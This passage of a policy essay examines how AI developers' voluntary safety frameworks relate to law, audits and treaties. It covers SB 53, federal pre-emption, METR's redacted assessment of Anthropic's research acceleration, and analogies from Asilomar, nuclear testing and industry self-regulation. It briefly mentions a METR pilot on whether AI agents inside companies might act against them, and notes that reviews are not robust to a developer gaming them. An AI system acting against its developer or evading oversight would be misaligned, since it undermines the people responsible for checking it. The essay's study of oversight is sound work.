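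| Status in late 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | The Act's duties have applied since August 2025, and its fines since August 2026 |

### Federal attempts to override the states

The American state laws may not last in their present form, because Congress can override them. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the administration needs a court or Congress to set these laws aside.

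Members of Congress have proposed different bargains. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would pre-empt state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a stronger version that would also override state AI laws, but would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). By mid-November, Congress had not passed a comprehensive bill, although OpenAI and Anthropic both supported one (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026).

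The content of a federal law matters more for company commitments than whether it overrides state laws. If Congress pre-empted SB 53 and put little in its place, frameworks would go back to being voluntary in the United States. SB 53 and the RAISE Act hold developers mainly to frameworks that they write themselves. The Senate draft would go further by adding a general duty of care.

### Older laws that can enforce a promise

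A promise can also have legal consequences under laws that are not specific to AI. US federal and state consumer-protection laws forbid deceptive business practices. Roughly, a regulator has to show that a company's statement was likely to mislead people about something that mattered to them. Promises about the future are hard to enforce this way, because a company that meant what it wrote and later changed its mind may not have deceived anybody. Claims about current practice are easier to challenge, since they were either true or false when the company made them.

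California is now testing this approach in a suit that Attorney General Bonta filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance statutes, both much older than SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, when in fact it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". Barmann reports that OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

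SB 53 could still matter in a case like this, because California's unfair-competition law covers unlawful as well as deceptive acts, and breaching another statute can count as unlawful. But the claim about misleading assurances does not depend on SB 53. If it succeeds, the same reasoning will apply to safety statements in blog posts and interviews as well as frameworks, and to companies too small to be covered by the frontier laws. Florida sued OpenAI in June on a related theory, alleging that the company had concealed serious risks while marketing ChatGPT (Fischer, in *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*).

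Securities law becomes relevant when a company files to sell shares to the public. Its registration statement must not misstate an important fact or omit one that readers need to avoid being misled. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors who lose money can sue the company without proving it meant to deceive them. A company that told investors it tested every model under its framework, when it had skipped some of the tests, would therefore be taking a serious risk.

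General pledges carry much less legal risk for the company. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a claim that Hewlett-Packard shareholders brought after the chief executive broke the company's ethics code, because the court found that the code expressed aspirations. A company can also warn investors that it may change its safety policies, which makes a later change harder to challenge. Securities law compensates shareholders for losses on their shares, but it doesn't directly help people harmed by an unsafe model.

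The remaining route is negligence, which lets people sue a company that harmed them by failing to take reasonable care. To decide what care is reasonable, courts often look at what similar companies do. Wildeford, drawing on work by the legal scholars van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, argues that voluntary commitments can therefore shape liability. If most developers test for biological risks before release, a developer that does not will find it harder to argue that it was careful, even if it never promised to test. Consumer and securities law, by contrast, apply only to companies that have made a statement.

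However, common practice is only evidence of what is reasonable, and courts can demand more. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios, even though most tugboat owners did not supply radios. AI developers likewise could not protect themselves from liability just by all promising very little. But a negligence case needs an injured person who can prove that the carelessness caused the harm, so it usually comes too late to prevent the first accident.

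### A reason to promise less

SB 53 penalises a company for breaking its framework but not for writing a weak one. A company could write "independent experts will test every model before release" or "we use independent experts where appropriate". Both describe its approach to outside testing, as the law requires. A cautious lawyer would recommend the second, because only the first gives the Attorney General something definite to enforce. A company that has already published the stricter wording can replace it under the law's 30-day rule.

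In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the new law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. A suspicious reader might conclude that Anthropic put the commitments it was certain to keep in the enforceable document and its more ambitious ones in the voluntary document, where breaking them would carry no penalty.

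Anthropic may also have innocent reasons for keeping two documents. The voluntary policy includes goals and recommendations for the whole industry, which do not belong in a document about one company's legal compliance. California, New York and the EU also have different requirements, and a company could reasonably want a stable text for regulators and another that it can revise as it learns. If every experimental idea became enforceable on publication, Anthropic would probably publish fewer of them. Because the existence of two documents fits both the innocent and the suspicious reading, a line-by-line comparison would be more informative. The suspicious reading would be more plausible if definite promises about testing and safeguards appeared only in the voluntary policy.

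The separation may also protect Anthropic less than it seems to. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and a court might decide that the voluntary policy fits that definition, whatever its title. The law's ban on false statements also covers anything a frontier developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk, in any document, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Anthropic can therefore change a voluntary promise more freely than a legal one, but it risks violating SB 53 if it claims to be keeping a voluntary promise that it has broken.

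Before 2026, large developers did not have to publish a framework. Even if the law leads careful companies to write somewhat vaguer frameworks, it could still do good overall by forcing the least willing companies to produce one. That depends on how much the best frameworks were achieving.

### Do voluntary programmes delay law?

Critics of voluntary commitments argue that they can take the place of law instead of leading to it. The best-known experimental evidence comes from environmental policy. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2019) ran experiments with voters, activists and government officials, three groups that push for environmental rules. When companies adopted fairly modest voluntary programmes, all three groups became less inclined to seek much stricter government regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry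 took part.

The study is more persuasive than an ordinary opinion poll because it included officials and activists, who draft rules and campaign for them. But it measured stated preferences in an experiment, which are quite different from a legislature's vote after months of lobbying. Environmental harms are also more familiar than the risks from frontier AI. The finding about industry-wide participation may be the most relevant to AI, because governments have repeatedly sought commitments from all the leading developers at once.

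The record in AI partly supports the critics. Company promises did not stop legislators from acting, since California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, a year after the White House commitments. Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting in his veto message, which KQED quotes, that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". He did not argue that the voluntary commitments were enough. But a modest measure based on voluntary practice then took the place of the stricter one, which looks like the pattern in the experiments. If the companies had promised nothing, California might have passed a tougher law or no law at all, and nobody can observe which.

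The usual reply is that laws are better when companies have tried the practices voluntarily first. Wildeford considers it crucial to show that a practice works voluntarily before requiring it, because rules written in advance can backfire. His example is the American law on environmental reviews, which he says has delayed clean-energy projects for years. However, he does not think the voluntary stage can last, and he expects competition between companies to make binding rules necessary.

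Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, go further and prefer voluntary standards to regulation as a long-term approach. They argue that standards should be compared with real governments, which are often slow and short of expertise, rather than with an ideal regulator. They accept that standards are non-binding and that industry may capture the process. Their argument applies only loosely to safety frameworks, because it concerns standards that many parties negotiate openly, whereas each company writes its framework alone.

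Legislators can also use a law to test safety practices. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and eleven colleagues, presents SB 53 as a law of this kind. It lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose evidence about the results, and gives government bodies a role in checking that evidence. Legislators can then use the evidence to write more specific rules. If this works, they have less reason to wait for companies to test a practice voluntarily before passing a law.

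The voluntary period was also a limited test of frameworks. By 2025, companies had shown that they could write and publish them, but when California's legislators set out their reasons for SB 53, they did not claim that frameworks had made any model safer.

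## What audits and treaties need from developers beforehand

To find out whether a safety framework makes a model safer, outsiders have to examine what the company does in practice. Evaluators have begun to do this at several frontier developers, usually because the developers chose to give them access. Either audits need this cooperation, or legislatures have not yet tried very hard to make audits work without it.

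### What an evaluator needs

An evaluator needs records to start with. To check a company's claim that AI has not yet sped up its own research very much, an evaluator would want test scores for every internal model, the amount of computing behind each one, and some account of how staff use them. Anthropic publishes periodic risk reports assessing how dangerous its models are. No statute prescribed the evidence for its February 2026 section on automated research, which relied on internal tests of research skill, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026).

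A legislature can order companies to keep such records only from now on, but checking a claim about acceleration requires earlier ones. METR later measured Anthropic's progress against a baseline that began in March 2024, well before SB 53 existed. If Anthropic had kept neither its old scores nor the old models, a law passed in 2026 could not have recovered them.

Even a company with good records may overlook what is in them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, points out that Anthropic's own August 2026 report disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that the company had not noticed earlier. An inspector with a warrant might well have missed it too.

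The evaluator also needs access to models before release, which now depends mostly on good relations with developers. The British government told MPs on 3 December 2026 that its AI Security Institute "maintains strong relationships" with developers and tests the most capable models before deployment (UK Parliament's *USA* (2026)). Three months earlier, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British safety institute. Both accounts can be true, because a developer that takes part in voluntary testing can still decline individual tests.

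Law could compel this access. Techdirt's *Apparently The Real Reason Anthropic's Models Are Offline* (2026) recounts how the Trump administration forced Anthropic to shut down two models in June 2026, and a government that can do that can presumably also order a company to hand a model to a tester. Britain has less power over an American company, though it could make testing a condition of selling there. Compelling help is harder. A tester may need a version of the model without its usual filters, and an engineer who will explain why a result looks odd. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving METR what Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls "employee-like access". A court could order a company to provide a login, but would struggle to make its employees talk to testers as they talk to each other.

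A standard of evidence is even more difficult. Many of the claims that matter have no written standard for an auditor to apply. METR (2026) reviewed the automated-research section of Anthropic's February report and concluded that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. The staff survey was one of the main problems. METR objected to its sample size and to how coarse its questions were and how they were framed, and thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk. Anthropic had considered the survey informative, and there was no agreed rule for how large or detailed such a survey should be.

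Tests of the models themselves have similar weaknesses. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, reports that small changes to the wording of a test can significantly alter a model's score, and that nobody yet knows how to make evaluations valid, reliable and comprehensive. It cites the British institute's own view that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. It also cites the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that a model that fails a test of biological knowledge probably can't help anyone build a weapon, but one that passes may still be unable to help a novice do it in practice.

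*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure. By August, models already scored so high on Anthropic's best task-based tests that the tests could no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. Such a test would remain uninformative even if a legislature made it the legal standard.

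Finally, an evaluator has to be free to publish. A contract with the developer usually settles this. Under METR's terms, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's reports, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing parts. Freedom to publish depends less on the developer's habits than the other three things an evaluator needs, because a statute could override the contract by requiring publication or confidential disclosure of the full text to a regulator.

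### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic gave METR access to an unusually wide range of internal records to study how much AI was speeding up AI research and development at the company. It let METR publish its conclusions, but not all of its evidence. METR's staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October, and the findings appeared on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

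METR mainly examined records and spoke with researchers. Anthropic provided scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and time with researchers who could explain the numbers, but it could decline individual requests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models itself.

For its main measurement, METR used an index that combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. It plotted the scores of successive Anthropic models over time and compared how steeply they rose before and after October 2025. If Anthropic never released a model, METR used the date when most employees could use it. Without the internal models, an outsider would have had fewer points to plot and none of the recent ones.

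After October 2025, scores rose about 1.9 times as fast as before, though the estimate varies with the method, as the table shows.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed relative to March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Same index, with other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
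| Overall judgement of most of the METR team | About 2 times on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them |

The 95 per cent interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or from the assumption about how difficult the benchmark tasks are. METR thought most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later rise look larger than it was.

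METR was less sure of the cause. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and it guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026, while other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that they now tried far more ideas. In informal office chat polls, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their work, though METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Even when experiments are quick to set up, researchers may still wait weeks for a training run.

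The published numbers alone suggest that progress has sped up, but they do not establish METR's judgement that the rate had roughly doubled, because an estimate falls to 1.1 under a reasonable alternative. METR also relied on evidence that readers could not see. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. METR added a table of what it could and could not discuss, and conceded that readers had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

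Anthropic said that the redactions removed confidential information that could accelerate other developers. This is a plausible safety reason, since a description of what speeds up AI research would help anyone trying to speed it up. A company would also want to hide that description from its competitors for commercial reasons. Both motives call for the same redactions, so an outsider can't tell from them which one mattered.

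A House of Commons committee has since tested the explanation. Its chair, Liam Byrne, asked for the full report on 27 November. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused a week later in a letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). The letter cited the commercial sensitivity of the material and the risk of accelerating others, and accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne replied the same day in a letter with the same title (Byrne, 2026), asking for a copy in confidence by 11 December. His reply is a good one, because the danger that rivals will read something is a reason not to publish it, but a much weaker reason to keep it from a committee that agrees not to publish it.

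### What the August report left out

METR also reviewed Anthropic's earlier public statements. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI assistance was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026)). The private version, which METR read, was less definite. Its central estimate was a speedup of just under twofold. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true speedup could plausibly be more than twofold.

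Brinsa reports that METR used the private figures to calculate the speed-up implied by one of Anthropic's main indicators, and got 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public report was literally accurate, but it understated the acceleration by leaving out how close the estimate was to two and how uncertain Anthropic was about it. An auditor who only checked each published sentence against the data would probably have passed the report.

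The difference matters because Anthropic's own policy has an early-warning threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the full assessment alongside Anthropic's policy and said it looked to her as though the company had crossed it (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

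METR could make this comparison only because Anthropic had shown it the private text. A year earlier, Anthropic had also shared redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR acknowledged at the time that its practices would not be robust to a developer that tried to game the review. The best argument that audits depend on developers is that an evaluator has to rely on a developer's honesty if the developer chooses which drafts, numbers and staff the evaluator sees.

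But Anthropic invited the scrutiny, so its conduct is a guide only to what a willing company will provide. Google, Meta and OpenAI also volunteered, joining Anthropic in the pilot exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined whether AI agents working inside the companies might act against them. METR stated that none of the four had redacted anything important to its conclusions, except where the report noted it. These cases are not evidence of what an unwilling company could withhold from an inspector with legal powers.

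### States sign treaties, but companies run the systems

The governments that signed the 1963 treaty on nuclear tests, some of which had earlier observed a voluntary moratorium, ran the test sites themselves. A government that signed a treaty on frontier AI would mostly be making promises about private companies, and it could credibly promise only what it could observe and enforce at home. If it could not tell whether a company had started a forbidden training run, other states would have little reason to rely on its promise, even if it was sincere.

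Scholefield and colleagues propose a "conditional AI safety treaty" triggered mainly by the amount of computation used in training. Any developer above a set threshold would have to accept audits of its models, information security and internal governance. An international network of government AI institutes would oversee the audits and have authority to pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

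The threshold picks out models that deserve a closer look without requiring anyone to judge how dangerous they are, on the theory that more computation tends to produce more capable models. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review set it anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold range that is entirely below the 10^26 in California's law. Because training keeps getting more efficient, two of the researchers they cite would revise the number as often as every couple of months, much faster than countries normally amend treaties.

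This treaty would make audits compulsory, so developers would not need to have promised anything, but somebody would have to be able to carry the audits out. An institute that orders a pause has to explain why the risk is unacceptable, and Scholefield and colleagues accept that present tests can't provide total confidence either way. The treaty therefore depends on some earlier work on measurement, much of which has so far required access to developers' models and data.

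*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions and leave companies almost entirely to their national regulators. It would examine whether a country's regulations and their enforcement met an agreed minimum. The proposal is modeled on existing bodies for aviation, shipping and anti-money laundering.

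Participating states would apply pressure through trade by banning imports of goods that had uncertified AI anywhere in their supply chains. They could also refuse to export specialised chips to uncertified countries. Trager and colleagues suggest making these bans a condition of certification. States usually struggle to act together against a violator because each would prefer that another bore the cost. This condition would make punishment the default, so states would have to coordinate to avoid imposing it.

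A government in this scheme has a strong reason to control its developers, and a developer has a strong reason to want its government certified. Neither needs a history of good behaviour. The proposal does depend on a competent domestic regulator and international agreement on minimum standards. Trager and colleagues list industry as only one of several parties that would help develop those standards, and governments may not wait for companies to do so. Britain's prime minister has called for international agreement on four "guardrails", and the AI Security Institute plans to publish details of new technical standards before the G20 meeting in Miami.

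The dispute over METR's redactions suggests why certifying countries may be more realistic than sending international inspectors into companies. Anthropic would not show the full report to a parliamentary committee in a friendly country. It is unlikely to be more willing to show one to a team that included officials from China, and the American government might not allow it. Trager and colleagues warn that some states may try to use a monitoring body to obtain a laboratory's technology.

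### The dependence argument, premise by premise

The argument that audits and treaties need informal commitments first has four premises:

1. An audit or a treaty needs reliable information about what happens inside a developer.
2. Only the developer can supply that information.
3. A government cannot compel the developer to supply it in a usable form.
4. A developer will supply it willingly only if it has already committed itself to outside scrutiny.

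If all four claims are true, a government that wants an audit or a treaty has to wait for developers to make the commitments. The first claim is fairly safe to accept, but each of the others faces a serious objection.

The second premise does not hold for some purposes, because outsiders can monitor computing hardware without a developer's goodwill. Scholefield and colleagues quote a description of computing power as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", meaning that an outsider can find large concentrations of chips, a supplier can refuse to sell them, and an official can count them. Because the supply chain is also concentrated, a government could learn who owns the chips from the firms that make and sell them. Trager and colleagues suggest a registry of specialised AI hardware with a unique identifier for each device. A treaty that capped computing capacity could rely heavily on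 this monitoring.

An inspector can learn much less from it about what the chips are doing, such as whether a data centre is training a new model or answering customers' questions. METR's assessment provides a more difficult example. If faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, an official who tracked only compute could not have explained why the pace of progress roughly doubled. The second premise therefore does not hold for a treaty about the quantity of hardware, but it remains largely true for one about what models can do or how quickly they improve.

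The natural objection to the third premise is that inspectors with legal powers could enter offices, copy files and question staff under oath. Legislatures have similar tools, and Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. METR saw evidence that the public did not. That evidence already exists in a form METR could use, and a subpoena could in principle reach all of it. By contrast, Byrne's committee has so far only made a request, and would find it hard to enforce an order against a company based abroad.

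Compulsion may still produce worse information than voluntary cooperation. An inspector has to know what to ask for, while METR could talk to researchers who pointed out what mattered. Companies that expect a subpoena may also write less down. Mowshowitz (2026) observed in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report revealed many things, some of them alarming, that the company had no obligation to disclose. A forced disclosure might have revealed less. A legislature can respond by specifying which records companies must keep and by protecting staff who speak openly, as SB 53 already does for some warnings. A government can therefore get usable information by compulsion, contrary to the third premise, though goodwill probably makes the information better and easier to get.

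The fourth premise is the weakest, because a company may cooperate for reasons unrelated to an earlier promise. Under a mandatory pre-deployment audit, it could not sell a model until an auditor was satisfied, so it would bear the consequences of any missing records. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, whose treaty proposals Scholefield and colleagues discuss, want developers to bear this burden and provide "affirmative evidence of safety". Similarly, a drug company will hand over its trial results without having promised openness, because it cannot sell the drug otherwise.

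An audit before release would have come too late for what METR was studying, because the models that speed up Anthropic's research do so inside the company, sometimes before they are released and sometimes without ever being released. The audit would have to come before internal use, or at fixed points during training. It would also need a meaningful test. If an auditor demands proof of safety and no available test can provide it, an honest auditor must either pass no model or accept something less than proof.

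Warrants, chip registries and bans on unapproved sales would give a government more power to demand evidence, but wouldn't help it decide what the evidence means. Someone first has to test methods on real internal data and find out, for example, that a staff survey is too small or that a benchmark has saturated. So far, evaluators have done much of this work with developers' consent.

However, they depend on developers' practice, which can begin without a promise. METR's staff started their assessment on 12 August, weeks before Anthropic publicly committed to stronger outside assessment in September and signed the accord's pledge on independent evaluators. A government could also start the practice by requiring one or two developers to admit evaluators for a trial period before it wrote a standard for the rest.

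## What happened in other industries and in arms control

Most promises by AI developers are less than four years old, too recent to show whether informal restraint usually leads to formal rules. Other fields have longer records. Biologists, nuclear-armed states, electricity companies and chemical manufacturers each restrained themselves for a time when no law required it. Drug makers, by contrast, had not promised to test their medicines for safety when Congress required them to.

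### Biologists pause their own experiments

In the early 1970s biochemists learned to combine genes from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. One of its pioneers, Paul Berg, was working with genes from a tumour virus. A colleague, Robert Pollack, worried that these genes might get into *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg held off on the work because he could not be sure that he and his staff were safe.

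By the summer of 1973, other researchers had put genes for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*. Berg and a small group of scientists responded with an open letter, published in *Science* on 26 July 1974. They asked for a temporary ban on experiments with animal tumour viruses and on experiments that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs, according to Time's *Doomsday*. Many scientists protested, but every researcher observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

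Nobody inspected the laboratories, but academic scientists get credit for experiments by publishing them, and publication would have exposed anyone who broke the moratorium. The moratorium was also short. In February 1975, seven months after the letter, about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, with lawyers and 16 journalists present. They agreed, though not unanimously, that the research should go ahead under strict guidelines.

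The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued those guidelines in July 1976. The guidelines matched a level of containment to each type of experiment, much as an if-then commitment matches safeguards to a model's abilities. Laboratories at the highest level needed airlocks and showers at the exit. For some experiments, researchers had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

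Here informal restraint did lead fairly directly to more formal rules, because the Asilomar recommendations went to the NIH committee that wrote the guidelines. But the guidelines were not a statute, and no federal bill on the subject became law. The guidelines worked partly because the NIH paid for most of the research and could withdraw the money.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 treaty proposal, cites Asilomar as evidence that scientists may voluntarily accept bans on research, and notes that the resulting guidelines prohibited some experiments outright, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous organisms. That is a fair reading, but restraint was easier for the biologists than it is for AI companies. Commercial interest had only begun to appear. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974,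 during the moratorium, and Genentech, the first big company built on it, was founded in 1976. The danger also turned out to be small, and the NIH could amend its guidelines as researchers gained experience. Asilomar therefore doesn't show whether the scientists would have held back for years from work that was both dangerous and very profitable.

In 1939, a handful of physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that Germany might use. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 studies, reports that a case study of physicist Leó Szilárd's campaign for secrecy found limited or ambiguous success at best.

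### The nuclear powers stop testing, then start again

From November 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain suspended nuclear tests while they negotiated a permanent ban. Each government promised only a temporary halt, and no treaty bound them.

The governments could detect a large explosion in the atmosphere from abroad. Underground tests were harder to detect, because a small one can look like an earthquake on a seismograph. The West therefore wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. The Soviet Union feared that the inspectors would spy and discover that it had far fewer deliverable weapons than it claimed, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Time's *World Test Ban Chronology* reports that in August 1960 the Soviet Union offered three inspections, while the United States suggested 20. By November 1961 the Soviet Union would accept none.

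The moratorium was under strain well before it ended. In *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, a collection of declassified documents, Burr and Montford (2003) describe pressure on Presidents Eisenhower and Kennedy to resume testing so that the United States could develop smaller battlefield weapons. The Soviet government also faced pressure to test. France, which had made no promise, tested its first bomb in February 1960. In May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and the talks collapsed for the rest of Eisenhower's presidency.

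On 31 August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, and exploded a bomb the next day. It must have prepared the test while the moratorium was still in force. The moratorium covered only explosions, so these preparations did not breach it, but they gave the Soviet Union a head start. The United States resumed underground testing about two weeks later and atmospheric testing the following spring.

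On 5 August 1963 the three governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The informal moratorium came first, but it is doubtful that it caused the treaty. The United States had proposed starting with an atmospheric ban as early as February 1960. According to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered one again in September 1961 and pointed out that it would need no inspections. The Soviet Union rejected the first offer during the moratorium and the second soon after it ended.

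The new tests produced more radioactive fallout, and Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty* attributes the treaty to public alarm about it. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 probably helped too. On this account, the collapse of the moratorium contributed more to the treaty than the moratorium itself. The negotiations of 1958 to 1961 may still have been useful, since both sides learned from them which kinds of test they could agree to ban without inspectors.

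The treaty was also easier to keep than the moratorium, because it left underground testing legal. EBSCO's *Nuclear Powers Sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty* notes that underground testing increased after 1963. The treaty banned tests that the signatories could detect, and they moved their programmes underground, where they had been unable to agree on how to monitor testing.

### Nuclear operators inspect each other

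In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A panel appointed by President Carter recommended that the industry set up its own safety body, and the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a government agency, already regulated the operators, so formal rules came before informal ones.

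US nuclear plant operators promised to meet performance standards that they helped the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) write, and to let its teams inspect their plants. The teams include staff from other operators, who know what a well-run plant looks like. By 2011, INPO was inspecting 104 reactors, run by 26 companies at 66 sites, every 24 months (Oil & Gas Journal, *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*).

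INPO had no legal power to punish anyone, but it could put pressure on operators that performed poorly. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes a closed session at an annual conference where chief executives see all the operators ranked from best to worst. According to slides from the Washington think tank CSIS, INPO could also take its complaints to a company's board, its pressure could lead to a plant's shutdown, and its ratings affected insurance premiums. The NRC's authority reinforced this pressure. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* reports that INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant. The NRC could then carry out its own inspection, and in one case it ordered a shutdown.

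The operators also had a strong reason to care about each other's plants. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the main history of INPO, takes its title from the idea that an accident at one plant could ruin every operator. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, each operator must contribute to the compensation after a major accident at anyone's reactor. Reddy, who writes about insurance for AI, argues that this gave every operator a stake in the others' safety.

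Some operators resisted INPO in its first five years, according to the CSIS slides, and the industry responded by giving it more authority. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that American reactors ran about 60 per cent of the time in 1979 and more than 90 per cent by 2010. None has had an accident as serious as Three Mile Island since. INPO was not the only cause of these improvements, because the NRC also tightened its own rules after the accident. Much of what INPO asked for was also profitable, since an operator earns more from a reactor that rarely has to stop.

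A serious weakness of the arrangement is that INPO's reports are confidential. Secrecy probably makes plant staff more candid with inspectors, but the public has to take the results on trust. Greenpeace objects to this and points out that INPO did not prevent a near miss at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where operators discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten deep into the lid of the reactor vessel.

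Every American company with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, but several reactor start-ups are reluctant to join, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *A Critical Moment For The Nuclear Safety Policeman*. INPO's early members were established utilities that had lived through the same accident. It has less experience persuading young companies that compete with each other and don't share that history.

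### Chemical companies promise to improve

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of chemical companies fell from 30 to 14 per cent. In October 1989 the industry's American trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

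Responsible Care had ten principles and six codes, which together contained over 100 management practices. The codes set out what companies had to organise, but no specific targets for results. For example, the pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much. King and Lenox observe that a company could have met it by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the result to the association, signed by the chief executive. A member of the association's board called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the programme, but had never done so by the time of King and Lenox's study.

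In a 2000 study, King and Lenox tested whether members of Responsible Care cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They could do this because a 1986 US law required factories to report their toxic emissions publicly. The data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the companies were members in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the facilities.

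To avoid penalizing companies for being big or in a dirty line of business, King and Lenox estimated how much a facility of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit, weighting each of 246 chemicals by toxicity. A facility that emitted more than this counted as dirty for its type. They then averaged the scores across each company's facilities and measured how the scores changed from year to year.

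Members polluted more than comparable non-members when the programme began. This may be because companies with more to hide had more to gain from looking respectable, or because they had more to learn. After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was small, about a ninth of the typical variation in a company's yearly improvement, but statistically significant.

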